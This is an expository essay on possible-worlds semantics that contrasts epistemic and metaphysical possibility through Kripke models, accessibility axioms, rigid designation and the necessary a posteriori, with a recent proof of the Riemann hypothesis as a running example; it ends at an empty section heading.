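# Possible-worlds semantics and the difference between epistemic and metaphysical possibility

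## What might be and what might have been

Possibility comes in several kinds, and English often uses the same words for them. "Japan may have won the Second World War" means that a Japanese victory is still an open question, so it is false for anyone who knows how the war ended. A historian who knows that Japan lost can still defend "Japan might have won the Second World War", because it concerns how the war could have gone. Philosophers call the "may" sentence a claim of epistemic possibility, from the Greek word for knowledge, and the "might" sentence a claim of metaphysical possibility.

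Possible-worlds semantics is the standard logical account of both what might be and what might have been. Roughly, a claim is possible if it is true at some member of a range of alternatives, and necessary if it is true at every member. Logicians call the alternatives *points* when they want to assume nothing about their nature. For claims about what could have been, the points are *possible worlds*, which are ways things could have been, complete in every detail. For claims about what might be true, for all someone knows, logicians usually keep the same definitions and change only the range of alternatives. Critics reply that this blurs a real distinction between the two kinds of possibility.

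Wording alone does not settle which kind of possibility a speaker has in mind. "Might have" also has an epistemic use. A fan who missed the match can say "He might have won", meaning that for all she knows he did. One test is to add "but he didn't", which is fine if she is talking about a lost chance but sounds contradictory if she is reporting her own uncertainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives a similar example, "Aristotle might not have been a philosopher". This is true as a metaphysical claim if there is at least one possible world in which Aristotle took up another line of work, but it is true as an epistemic claim only if our evidence about the actual Aristotle leaves open whether he ever did any philosophy.

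Conditionals divide in the same way. Anyone convinced that somebody shot Kennedy can safely accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did." It is much bolder to claim that another person would have shot him if Oswald had not, and this appeals mainly to people who believe in a second gunman.

### The kinds of possibility

A claim is *epistemically possible* for a person or group, or relative to a body of information, when the available information does not rule it out. For example, a detective may begin a case with almost anyone as a suspect and shorten the list as evidence comes in, although nothing about the crime itself has changed.

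Epistemic possibility is therefore always relative to some information, even when the sentence does not mention any. Someone who has not seen her grandmother's travel plans can truly say "Perhaps my grandmother is in Venezuela", while a cousin who has just heard that the trip is off cannot. Once the cousin calls to tell her, she can no longer truly say it either. The relevant information can also be something that nobody has yet. In a case from the philosopher Ian Hacking, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mate of a salvage ship makes mistakes in working from an old log and concludes that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows anything to the contrary, but a more careful reading of the log would have shown that the wrecked ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judges that the mate said something false.

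*Metaphysical possibility* is what could have been the case, regardless of what anyone knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the examples that a person's parents could have never met and that life could have never developed on Earth. On the face of it, neither is about evidence. The cousin's news changes whether the grandmother may be in Venezuela, but not whether she could have gone there. The difference also matters in practice. Somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella can use the information that it may be raining outside, but is not helped by the information that it could have rained today.

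Philosophers usually list two more kinds of possibility. A claim is *logically possible* if it involves no contradiction, so a married bachelor is logically impossible once we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". A claim is *physically possible* (many philosophers say "nomically possible") if it is compatible with the laws of nature. Travelling faster than light is physically impossible, but the idea involves no contradiction.

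On a common view, these kinds of possibility are nested: whatever is physically possible is metaphysically possible, and whatever is metaphysically possible is logically possible. Philosophers dispute the boundaries. Necessitarians, for example, hold that the laws of nature could not have been different, which would remove most or all of the gap between physical and metaphysical possibility. Epistemic possibility has no fixed place in this ordering because, unlike the other kinds, it varies with what people know.

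### Where epistemic and metaphysical possibility come apart

Japan's victory is metaphysically possible because the war could have ended differently, but it is not epistemically possible because we know that Japan lost. Every known contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, gives a similar example. Even a fact beyond all doubt can be contingent. Descartes's information ruled out the possibility that he didn't exist, so his existence was epistemically necessary for him, but he might never have been born.

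The opposite case is a claim that is impossible although nobody can yet rule it out, and mathematics is the natural place to look for one. The Riemann hypothesis, formulated by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes it as the claim that, some trivial cases aside, this function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. For 167 years nobody knew whether this was true. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

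Before that month, then, a mathematician could truly say "The Riemann hypothesis may be false". But on the usual view of mathematics, the hypothesis could not have been false, in 1859 or at any other time.

A simpler case shows the reason for the usual view. In *Naming and Necessity*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke discusses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which had no proof when he lectured on it in 1970. Suppose the conjecture is true. For it to have been false, some even number greater than 2 would have had to lack a suitable pair of primes. But that number would have to come from the same series of 4, 6, 8 and so on, and on our supposition direct computation can find a pair for each member. If the results of computation are necessary, no number in the series could have lacked its pair. Kripke explicitly assumes that arithmetical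 results are necessary and that the conjecture is either true or false whether or not anyone can prove it. The same view of mathematics applies to the zeta function. It is hard to see what it would mean for that very function to have had its zeros elsewhere.

Overlooking the distinction between epistemic and metaphysical possibility leads to a puzzle. In October 2026 it seemed right to say that the Riemann hypothesis was possibly true, and also that it was possibly false. Suppose that both remarks concern mathematical possibility. A mathematical claim has its truth value by necessity, so if the hypothesis is possibly true it is necessarily true, and if it is possibly false it is necessarily false, which is a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this puzzle using Goldbach's conjecture, and its solution also applies here. The two remarks were both true as epistemic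 claims, because people's knowledge left both answers open, but they imply nothing about what could have been.

### Strict and deep epistemic possibility

So far "epistemically possible" has meant possible given what somebody actually knows. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this *strict* epistemic possibility in *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (2011). Until 20 November 2026, it was strictly possible for nearly everyone that the Riemann hypothesis was false. Alpöge had presumably ruled this out somewhat earlier, and it is still strictly possible for anyone who has not heard the news.

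*Deep* epistemic possibility concerns what is open before anyone knows anything. One could count every sentence as deeply possible, because someone who knows nothing can rule nothing out, but this lets in contradictions, and Chalmers finds it too permissive for most purposes. He works mainly with a stricter standard, on which a claim is deeply possible when reasoning alone, without evidence from experience, could not rule it out. This reasoning is idealised to ignore limits of memory, patience and lifespan, so a claim that reasoning could refute is deeply impossible even if the refutation would take an enormous amount of thought. His example is the claim that Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample, which would require positive whole numbers such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* with *n* greater than 2.

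By this standard, it was never deeply possible that the Riemann hypothesis was false, even while this was strictly possible for almost every mathematician alive. But nobody could be sure of that before the proof. Kripke points out that even if a mathematical claim is necessary if true, it doesn't follow that anyone could settle it by reasoning, since there may be no proof to find. Alpöge's proof removes that doubt for the Riemann hypothesis, at least if the axioms behind it are knowable without experience. No human reader is likely to work through its 17 million lines of code unaided, but a proof's length doesn't matter under the idealisation.

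Ordinary talk of what "may" be so seems to fall between strict and deep possibility. Someone who knows that the library closes at noon on Saturdays, and knows that it is Saturday afternoon, should not say that the library may be open, even if she has not yet put the two facts together. Weatherson and Egan, in *Epistemic Modals and Epistemic Modality*, take cases like this to show that a claim can fail to be possible for us even though we do not yet know that it is false. They also consider a stronger requirement, on which anything inconsistent with what we know is impossible for us, however hard the inconsistency is to find. On this requirement, it was never epistemically possible that Fermat's last theorem was false, even before there was a proof. Weatherson and Egan do not endorse the stronger requirement. One objection to it is that mathematicians who said in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis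 may be false would have been mistaken if the hypothesis follows from what they knew, yet they seem to have described their own situation accurately.

### A priori, analytic and necessary

A truth is *a priori* if someone could know it without evidence from experience, and *a posteriori* if it can be known only with such evidence. It is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, and analytic if the meanings of the words make it true, as with "bachelors are unmarried". According to the philosopher Scott Soames (2006), in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, the dominant analytic philosophy of the mid-twentieth century treated the a priori, the necessary and the analytic as one and the same. Kripke separated them. *What Does Kripke Mean by "A Priori"?* (Baumann, 2011) places the a priori in epistemology, the necessary in metaphysics and the analytic in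 semantics. Kripke stipulates that analytic truths are both necessary and a priori, but he takes any further link between the notions to need an argument.

He also warns against reading "can" as "must". An a priori truth is one that somebody can know without experience, but many people who know it may have learned it from experience. His example is a computing machine that gives the answer to whether a certain number is prime. If no person has done the calculation, those who believe the answer rely on a posteriori evidence about the laws of physics and the machine's construction.

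The Riemann hypothesis is now a large example of the same thing. Alpöge published no human-readable paper, and by his account written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Lean and Mathlib communities instead cite dozens of people who compiled the code successfully, two independent tools that matched its theorem to the library's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers in different programming languages. This is excellent evidence, but it is about the behaviour of computers. Most, and perhaps all, of the people who know that the hypothesis is true therefore know an a priori truth a posteriori. Whether it is also analytic is a separate and older dispute. Kant held that arithmetic is a priori but not analytic, while the logical positivists held that all of mathematics is analytic,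 and proving the hypothesis does not settle which view is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a natural argument that the a priori truths and the necessary truths are the same. To learn something is to rule out some of the possible worlds, and a person with no evidence can rule out none of them. What she could know by reasoning alone must therefore be true at every possible world, and she could know whatever is true at every possible world. If this is right, deep epistemic possibility and metaphysical possibility coincide, and possible worlds can represent both. Kripke's best-known examples, such as "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and "Water is H₂O", count against the argument because they appear to be necessary truths that no one could know without evidence.

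### The objections

Critics of possible-worlds semantics raise three objections, all of which concern how far one formalism can represent both epistemic and metaphysical possibility.

- The *objection from equivocation*: do arguments in this style support "it is possible that" in the epistemic sense and then use it in the metaphysical sense?
- The *objection from missing worlds*: if some of the things that people cannot rule out are true at no possible world, how can possible worlds represent what people do not know?
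- The *objection from logical form*: does epistemic "might" mean "true at some point in a certain range" at all, whatever the points are?

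## How possible-worlds semantics gives modal claims truth conditions

All three objections concern a short set of definitions that logicians worked out to solve a problem about "necessarily" and "possibly". The truth value of "not *p*" depends only on the truth value of *p*, and the same holds for the other connectives of elementary logic, but not for "necessarily". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, John's only pets are two dogs. "All John's dogs are mammals" and "All John's pets are mammals" are both true, but only the first stays true with "necessarily" in front of it, because John could have had a canary. Whether "necessarily *p*" is true therefore depends on how things could have been, as well as how they are.

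A *model* does this with three ingredients:

- a set of points, with at least one member;
- an accessibility relation, which fixes the points that count as possible from each point (*x* "reaches" *y* when *y* counts as possible from *x*);
- a *valuation*, which makes each simple sentence true or false at each point.

Connectives such as "not" and "and" work point by point, so "not *p*" is true at a point exactly when *p* is false there. The modal words have clauses of their own:

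- "Necessarily *p*", or □*p*, is true at *x* if and only if *p* is true at every point that *x* reaches.
- "Possibly *p*", or ◇*p*, is true at *x* if and only if *p* is true at some point that *x* reaches.

"Necessarily" thus behaves like "every" and "possibly" like "some", and "possibly *p*" is equivalent to "not necessarily not *p*". John's pets are not necessarily mammals because there is an accessible point at which he has a canary. The clauses in this form come from Kripke's *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I* (1963). Kripke also designates one point in each model as the "real world", and a sentence is true in the model when it is true at that point.

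### Accessibility and the modal axioms

Logicians had rival systems of modal logic for decades before they had possible-worlds semantics. The systems differed mostly over sentences with one modal word inside another, such as "If something is necessary, then it is necessary that it is necessary." On Kripke's approach, whether this principle holds depends on the accessibility relation.

Under axiom T, □*p* → *p*, whatever is necessary is true. The axiom holds in every model whose relation is *reflexive*, meaning that each point reaches itself. In such a model, if □*p* is true at *x*, then *p* is true at every point that *x* reaches, including *x* itself. Without reflexivity the axiom can fail. If *x* does not reach itself, and *p* is false at *x* and true everywhere else, then □*p* is true at *x* but *p* is not.

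Axiom 4, □*p* → □□*p*, says that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. It holds when the relation is *transitive*, meaning that if *x* reaches *y* and *y* reaches *z*, then *x* reaches *z*. Suppose that □*p* is true at *x*, and let *y* be any point that *x* reaches and *z* any point that *y* reaches. By transitivity *x* reaches *z*, so *p* is true at *z*. This holds for every *z* that *y* reaches, so □*p* is true at *y*. That in turn holds for every *y* that *x* reaches, so □□*p* is true at *x*. Kripke states the same principle in terms of possibility, as the claim that whatever is possibly possible is possible.

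By axiom 5, ◇*p* → □◇*p*, whatever is possible is necessarily possible. The axiom holds when the relation is *Euclidean*, meaning that if *x* reaches both *y* and *z*, then *z* reaches *y*. Suppose ◇*p* is true at *x*, so that *x* reaches some *y* where *p* is true. Any point *z* that *x* reaches must also reach *y*, so ◇*p* is true at *z*. Therefore □◇*p* is true at *x*. If some such *z* did not reach *y*, we could let *p* be true only at *y*, and the axiom would fail at *x*.

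The system with both T and 5 is called S5. Its accessibility relation is reflexive and Euclidean, and any such relation is also symmetric and transitive. It is symmetric because if *x* reaches *y*, then since *x* also reaches itself, *y* must reach *x*. It is transitive because if *x* reaches *y* and *y* reaches *z*, then by symmetry *y* also reaches *x*, so *x* must reach *z*. The points therefore fall into separate groups, and within a group every point reaches every point. If we consider only one group, we can ignore the accessibility relation, and "necessarily *p*" is true when *p* is true at all the points. This is the familiar idea of necessity as truth at all possible worlds.

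Many philosophers accept all three axioms for metaphysical possibility. For epistemic possibility, □*p* becomes "she knows that *p*" and ◇*p* becomes "for all she knows, *p*". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains, T then means that what someone knows is true, and 4 means that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Axiom 5 is much less plausible on this reading. Suppose a coin has landed heads, but a bad reflection convinces Ana that she has seen tails. She does not know that it landed tails, because it didn't. So, for all she knows, it landed heads. But she does not know that heads is still possible, because she thinks she has ruled it out. The same clauses can therefore work for both kinds of possibility, but the two accessibility relations may need different properties.

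### A coin in a box

A model can contain both relations. For example, somebody tosses a coin and shuts it in a box without looking. The coin has landed heads. The model has two points, *h* and *t*. "The coin landed heads" is true at *h*, and "The coin landed tails" is true at *t*. The metaphysical relation links each point to both points, because the toss could have gone either way. Before Ana opens the box, the epistemic relation also links each point to both, because she cannot tell how the coin landed.

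The actual situation is *h*, so we evaluate both claims there. "The coin may have landed tails" is true at *h* because *h* epistemically reaches *t*, and "The coin could have landed tails" is true at *h* because *h* metaphysically reaches *t*.

Now Ana looks carefully in the box. The epistemic relation changes so that each point reaches only itself, because at each point she has seen how the coin landed. The metaphysical relation stays the same, since looking does not change how the toss could have gone.

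| | The coin may have landed tails (epistemic) | The coin could have landed tails (metaphysical) |
|---|---|---|
| Before Ana looks | True: *h* reaches *t* | True: *h* reaches *t* |
| After Ana looks | False: *h* reaches only *h* | True: *h* reaches *t* |

The model also handles claims that mix the two kinds of possibility. After looking, Ana knows that the coin could have landed tails, because the only point she cannot rule out is *h*, and *h* metaphysically reaches *t*. She also could have known that the coin landed tails, because *h* metaphysically reaches *t*, and at *t* her information leaves open only tails. It is standard to define several relations on one set of points. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge*, for example, defines structures with a separate relation for each person whose knowledge is being modeled.

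So far the two relations have used the same points. Suppose, though, that Ana opens the box in October 2026, a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. She knows that the coin landed heads, but not whether the hypothesis is true. To represent this, add a third point *r*, where the coin landed heads and "The Riemann hypothesis is false" is true. That sentence is false at *h* and *t*. Let *h* and *r* epistemically reach each other and themselves, and let *r* metaphysically reach only itself. (A fuller model would also have a point with tails and a false hypothesis.)

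At *h*, "The Riemann hypothesis may be false" is now true and "The Riemann hypothesis could have been false" is false, as the usual view of mathematics requires. The hypothesis is false at every point metaphysically accessible from *r*, so it is necessarily false at *r*. It is therefore epistemically possible at *h* that the hypothesis is necessarily false. This also seems correct, since a mathematician who thought in October 2026 that the hypothesis may be false, and that mathematical truths are necessary, should have thought that it may be necessarily false.

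Nothing in the definition of a model excludes *r*. The points can be any objects, and a valuation can make any simple sentence true at any of them. In the model, "The Riemann hypothesis is false" is a simple sentence with no internal structure, so it can be true at *r*, just as "The coin landed heads" can. The definition also doesn't settle what *r* represents. Philosophers could take it to be a scenario, an impossible world or a mere list of sentences, and they would all get the same results. The only limit is that the ordinary clause for "not" still applies at *r*, so no sentence and its negation are both true there. Impossible worlds where logic fails would need different clauses.

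The objection from missing worlds therefore has to be against the further claim that every point in a model of knowledge is a possible world. It cannot be that the formalism has too few points.

### Pure and applied semantics

Philosophers mark this difference by separating *pure* semantics from *applied* semantics. Pure semantics is mathematics. It consists of sets, relations, and assignments of two values that we happen to call "true" and "false", and it includes the proofs about T, 4 and 5. Divers (2016), in *Philosophical Issues from Kripke's 'Semantical Considerations on Modal Logic'*, argues that we should not call it possible-worlds semantics, since it has no more to do with possible worlds than with angels or cities, and "angelic semantics" would be just as good a name.

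The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* says that the points commonly stand for stages of a process, states of information or locations in space, among other things. They could also be railway stations, with *x* reaching *y* when a direct train runs from *x* to *y*. "Possibly *p*" would then be true at a station when *p* is true at some station that a direct train from there reaches. Axiom 4 would fail if direct trains ran from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*, but not from *x* to *z*.

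Applied semantics, which Divers calls "impure", starts with a subject we can already identify, such as metaphysical possibility. It interprets the points as possible worlds and the relation as possibility relative to a world, and the result is meant as an account of modal claims. Theorems of pure semantics apply to the subject only if it has the structure they assume. For example, the proof that Euclidean relations validate axiom 5 does not show that people always know when they do not know something.

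The applied theory also commits those who accept it to claims about what exists. In a model with a single point, which reaches itself, everything true is also necessary. If the coin landed heads, "The coin could have landed tails" would be false in that model. Anyone who believes the coin could have landed tails, and accepts the applied theory as literally true, therefore needs a possible world that is not actual. Divers takes the commitment to non-actual worlds to come precisely from the belief that some truths are contingent.

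How much possible-worlds semantics has to explain depends on what its defenders claim for it, and Divers ranks five such claims from least to most ambitious. The first is that talk of worlds is just a helpful picture, the second that it is a useful instrument for testing arguments, and the third that it states literal truths about when modal sentences are true. The fourth is that it explains those semantic facts, and the fifth that it helps to explain the nature of possibility. Divers thinks only the last three claims raise questions about what possible worlds are. He adds that Kripke's formal theory was about validity, meaning which modal formulas hold in all models of a given kind, and was not presented as a theory of meaning.

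### Kripke's dice

In the preface to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke explains possible worlds with a school exercise in probability. Two dice, A and B, can fall in thirty-six ways. Two of these give a total of eleven (A shows 5 and B shows 6, or the reverse), so if all the ways are equally likely, the chance of eleven is 2/36, or 1/18. Kripke calls the thirty-six states miniature possible worlds, if we ignore everything except the dice and the numbers they show. One of them is actual. The other thirty-five are abstract states that the dice could have been in, and pupils doing the exercise don't suppose that these states are other pairs of dice somewhere else.

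No pupil asks how to tell which die is A in a state where the dice show 6 and 5, because we specify the state by saying what A shows and what B shows. If we described states by the numbers alone, without saying which die showed which, there would be only twenty-one of them. Kripke says possible worlds are little more than these miniature worlds "blown large".

The dice are a reassuring example partly because they hide the difference between the two kinds of possibility. Suppose the throw has already happened under a cup. A guesser still has to consider the same thirty-six states, but they now represent what she cannot rule out. The list of what may have happened is the same as the list of what could have happened, as with the coin before Ana looks, and no state of the dice corresponds to *r*.

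In a note, Kripke denies that possible worlds give a reductive analysis of modality, one that would reveal the ultimate nature of possibility and necessity. People make judgments such as "it might have been the case that" long before they have the abstract notion of a possible world, and someone who did not understand possibility would probably not understand that notion either. He says the main purpose of possible worlds was to let logicians study modal logic with the mathematical techniques that had succeeded in the rest of logic.

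### Kalhat's complaint

In *Primitive Modality and Possible Worlds* (2008), Javier Kalhat argues that possible worlds are unsuitable even for a theory that doesn't try to explain modality in non-modal terms. He thinks they give neither the meaning of ordinary modal claims nor what makes those claims true. His targets include David Lewis, who held that other worlds are concrete universes as real as ours, and philosophers who take worlds to be abstract representations, among whom he counts Kripke.

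One of Kalhat's arguments concerns the order of explanation. Suppose that Socrates is necessarily human. According to Kalhat, Socrates is human in every possible world where he exists because he could not exist without being human. If we instead explained the necessity by what is true in those worlds, we would be mistaking necessity for a kind of regularity, as if enough facts about what happens at various worlds could add up to a fact about what must happen.

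Another argument is that abstract worlds are irrelevant to what might have happened. Hubert Humphrey lost the American presidential election of 1968, but he might have won. Kalhat thinks that this is a fact about Humphrey, and that the existence of an abstract object representing him as winning doesn't constitute that fact any more than a consistent novel in which he wins does. He accepts the formal use of worlds, and credits them with making sense of axioms about which nobody had clear intuitions. But modal logic is an artificial language, so logicians can stipulate its meanings, whereas "might have won" already has a meaning in English.

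Kripke's disclaimer answers part of this. If we cannot learn the ultimate nature of possibility from worlds, he need not say that Humphrey might have won *because* of some fact about a world. He can accept that "possibly *p*" is true exactly when *p* is true at some possible world, and leave open which side explains the other. Kalhat allows that talk of worlds can bring out the consequences of a modal claim, and his view of the order of explanation seems compatible with Kripke's note. The coin model fits this too, since its epistemic relation stopped leading from *h* to *t* because Ana looked in the box, and it would be absurd to explain what she knows by the change in the relation.

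The disclaimer does not help anyone who makes a stronger claim about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that modal operators are semantically quantifiers over worlds, and that truth conditions in terms of worlds express the meanings of modal sentences. The linguist Angelika Kratzer's influential account of words such as "might" and "must" also treats them as quantifiers over worlds. These theories are about ordinary language, so their defenders need a separate reply.

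A reasonable reply is that a theory of meaning may use concepts that speakers never think of. "Most dogs bark" is true when the dogs that bark outnumber the dogs that don't. This is a good account of the sentence even if speakers are not thinking about the sizes of two sets. Kalhat would reply that speakers have some grasp of what they mean, and that Humphrey's wife was not talking about abstract objects when she consoled him after the election. That is a fair objection to a theory of what she had in mind, but a weaker one to a theory of when her remark is true. We can test the second kind of theory by checking whether it gets the truth values and inferences right. The objection from logical form is a test of this kind for epistemic "might".

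### From state descriptions to bare points

In the 1940s, Rudolf Carnap revived Leibniz's idea that necessary truths are true in all possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* (2010), he used *state descriptions*, which are sets of sentences that contain, for each simple sentence, either that sentence or its negation but not both. A sentence is necessary if it holds in every state description. By necessity Carnap meant logical truth, which he did not at first distinguish from truth by virtue of meaning.

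Carnap's method makes every simple sentence possible, because each belongs to some state description. If "The coin landed heads" and "The coin landed tails" are both simple, some state description contains both, unless a further rule forbids it.

During the 1950s several logicians, including Stig Kanger, Richard Montague and Jaakko Hintikka, began to use a relation between worlds. Hintikka was interested in knowledge as well as necessity, so the epistemic use of the formalism is nearly as old as the formalism itself. In a 1969 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he proposed that ascribing an attitude such as knowledge to someone means dividing the possible worlds into those that agree with the attitude and those that do not.

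In Kripke's first paper, from 1959, the points in a model were still assignments of values to sentences, but a model could contain any selection of them, whereas Carnap had always used them all. Carnap's approach had the odd result that "possibly *p*" was true for every simple sentence *p*. Kripke's removed it, since "possibly *p*" is false in a model whose only point makes *p* false. The 1959 paper had no accessibility relation.

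The 1963 paper added the relation and treated the points as bare markers, with a separate valuation specifying what is true at each. Two points can then agree on every simple sentence and still be distinct, which models of knowledge require. Suppose the only simple sentences are about how the coin landed. The same simple sentences are then true at a point where it landed heads and Ana has looked as at a point where it landed heads and she has not. The two points differ only in which points are epistemically accessible from them, and Carnap's method would count them as one. In a long footnote, Kripke listed Hintikka, Kanger and others who had reached similar results.

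In *Kripke on Modality*, John Burgess uses the dates to show that Kripke cannot have designed the formalism for metaphysical necessity, the notion of necessity in his later book *Naming and Necessity*. Burgess says that most of the mathematical work was complete by mid-August 1958, when the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* received an abstract of it. Kripke dates the main ideas of *Naming and Necessity* to 1963–64. Even in the winter of 1962, when he debated modal logic with W. V. Quine and Ruth Barcan Marcus, he did not insist on distinguishing necessity from analyticity.

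The argument concerns what Kripke had in mind, and it leaves open how well his models suit metaphysical possibility. But it does undermine one simple version of the complaint that the formalism blurs two kinds of possibility. According to that version, logicians built the formalism for what could have been and then stretched it to cover what people know. Burgess thinks the models belong to no particular conception of modality. Anyone who applies them to one must argue that the chosen class of models is right for it, and he thinks this largely philosophical task is usually harder than the mathematics.

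## Kripke's separation of necessity from a priori knowledge

At point *r* in the coin model, the Riemann hypothesis is false. Enough reasoning would have ruled *r* out, so points like it might be needed only for people who have not finished the mathematics. Kripke's examples in *Naming and Necessity* are harder to dismiss, because he thinks reasoning alone could never settle them. Most of them contain names, so his argument begins with how names work.

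### Rigid designation

"Nixon" and "the President of the United States in 1970" pick out the same man in the actual world, but they can pick out different people in other possible worlds. In a world where Hubert Humphrey won the 1968 election, the description picks out Humphrey, while "Nixon" still picks out Nixon, who lost.

Kripke calls an expression a *rigid designator* if it picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. His test is to ask whether something else could have fitted the expression. "The President in 1970" is not rigid, because someone other than Nixon could have been President then. "Nixon" is rigid, because nobody else could have been Nixon. It is rigid even though Nixon might have had a different name, because we describe other possible worlds in our own language, whatever language their inhabitants speak.

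Some descriptions are rigid too. "The smallest prime" picks out the number 2 in every possible world, because 2 is the smallest prime in all of them. Names are rigid simply because we use them to talk about a particular thing, whatever properties it has in a given world.

This conflicts with a theory that Kripke attributes to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, on which a name is short for a description. If "Aristotle" meant "the greatest man who studied with Plato", then at a world where somebody else was Plato's greatest student, "Aristotle was fond of dogs" would be about that other man. Kripke thinks it is clearly still about Aristotle. Some defenders reply that in a modal sentence such as "Aristotle might have been fond of dogs", we can first use the description to find the actual man and then ask what might have been true of him. But "Aristotle was fond of dogs" contains no modal word,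 and we can still ask whether it correctly describes a situation that never arose.

Kripke allows that a description can *fix the reference* of a name without giving its meaning. Somebody might introduce "Hesperus" as the name of the bright body in a certain part of the evening sky. Once the name is in use, we can say that Hesperus might have been somewhere else that evening.

### Hesperus and Phosphorus

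"Hesperus" was a name for a bright body seen in the evening and "Phosphorus" for one seen in the morning. Both are the planet Venus. In *Kripke on Modality*, Burgess gives a short proof that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is therefore necessary. The proof starts with any possible world *w* where Venus exists.

1. "Hesperus" picks out the same thing at *w* as at the actual world, because it is rigid.
2. At the actual world, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" pick out the same thing.
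3. "Phosphorus" picks out the same thing at *w* as at the actual world, because it is also rigid.

So both names pick out Venus at *w*, and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true there. The proof fails for non-rigid expressions. Benjamin Franklin was both the inventor of bifocals and the first Postmaster General of the United States, but two different men could have fitted those descriptions.

Kripke separates a point of logic, that no object could have failed to be itself, from a claim about language, that ordinary names are rigid. It follows from the point of logic that if *x* is *y*, then *x* is necessarily *y*. This conditional has no counterexamples, because its first part is false if *x* and *y* are two objects, and its second part is true if they are one. Philosophers often derive it from the principle that identical things share all their properties, including the property of being necessarily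 identical to *x*. Maunu argues that the derivation fails as it is often presented, and that the principle is not needed. Kripke bases the claim about names on our understanding of sentences like the one about Aristotle and the dogs.

Non-identities are also necessary if accessibility is symmetric, as it is in S5. Suppose that two things are distinct but that at some accessible world they are one thing. Then they are one thing at every world accessible from that world. By symmetry, the actual world is one of these, which contradicts the supposition that they are distinct.

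Kripke holds that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessarily true. Someone who doubts this might describe a possible world where a planet other than Venus shines in the morning and people call it "Phosphorus". According to Kripke, another planet in that world has the place and the name that Phosphorus actually has, but Phosphorus itself, which is Venus, is still Hesperus. People could have seen one body in Hesperus's place in the evening and a different body in Phosphorus's place in the morning.

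No one could have worked out without astronomical observation that the two names belonged to one planet. In the 1962 debate, Marcus held that names are mere tags and that true identities between them are necessary. Kripke remembers her adding that we should be able to find out from a good dictionary whether two names have the same reference. Quine objected that we may tag Venus one evening and again before some sunrise, and that finding out we have tagged the same planet twice is an empirical discovery. Burgess reports that Kripke later judged Marcus right that the identity is necessary and Quine right that it is not analytic, but thought both were wrong not to distinguish necessity from analyticity.

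### The lectern

Kripke's clearest statement of how observation can lead to a necessary truth concerns a lectern. It comes from his paper "Identity and Necessity", which Soames (2005), in *Kripke on Epistemic and Metaphysical Possibility*, quotes at length. The argument has three steps:

1. If this lectern is not made of ice, then it is necessarily not made of ice.
2. This lectern is not made of ice.
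3. Therefore, this lectern is necessarily not made of ice.

Kripke thinks we know step 1 a priori, by philosophical analysis. He knows step 2 from experience, because the lectern looks like wood and does not feel cold. Step 3 follows from the other two, and we know it a posteriori because we need step 2 to derive it.

Steps 2 and 3 are both necessary truths that we know a posteriori, but Stephenson points out in *Kant and Kripke* that they differ in what we know. Someone who has touched the lectern but never thought about philosophy knows that it is not made of ice. This is a necessary truth, but she does not know that it is necessary, because for that she also needs step 1. Burgess uses the same distinction to explain where Kripke disagrees with Kant, who said that experience teaches us that something is so but not that it could not be otherwise. Kripke agrees that experience alone cannot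 teach us this, but denies that we can therefore do without experience.

Everything then depends on step 1. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke defends a similar claim about a wooden table in the lecture room. Somebody could have made a table out of ice from the Thames, given it exactly the same appearance and put it in the same place. Kripke judges that it would have been a different table. (The question is what the table could have been made of originally. Whether it could later turn into ice is another matter.)

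He also sketches something like a proof that a table could not have come from a different piece of matter. Let B be a table made from block A, and suppose somebody had also made a table, D, from another block, C. B and D would have been two tables. Distinct things are necessarily distinct, so D would not have been B even if nobody had made anything from A. This argument assumes that the table from C would have been D whether or not anyone used A, which is its weak point. Anyone who thinks B could have come from C will say that, with A unused, the table from C might have been B. In his 1980 preface, Kripke admits that the argument has problems he had not seen when he wrote it. Step 1 is therefore no better supported than the intuition about the two tables.

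For "Hesperus is Phosphorus", the equivalent of step 1 follows from the rigidity of the names and needs no intuition about origins. But Stephenson notes that even this may not be wholly a priori, because whether ordinary names are rigid depends on how people use them. Perhaps analysis alone tells us only that *if* the two names are rigid and Hesperus is Phosphorus, then it is necessarily Phosphorus. This correction is fair, but it doesn't support the view that all necessary truths are a priori, because it means we need more evidence from experience to learn that the identity is necessary.

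Burgess adds that it is easy to construct necessary a posteriori truths that do not fit the pattern. One example is "Hesperus is Phosphorus, or it rained in Oslo yesterday". This is necessary because its first half is. But we cannot know a priori that it is necessary if true, since we cannot rule out by reasoning alone that only the rain makes it true.

### Water and parents

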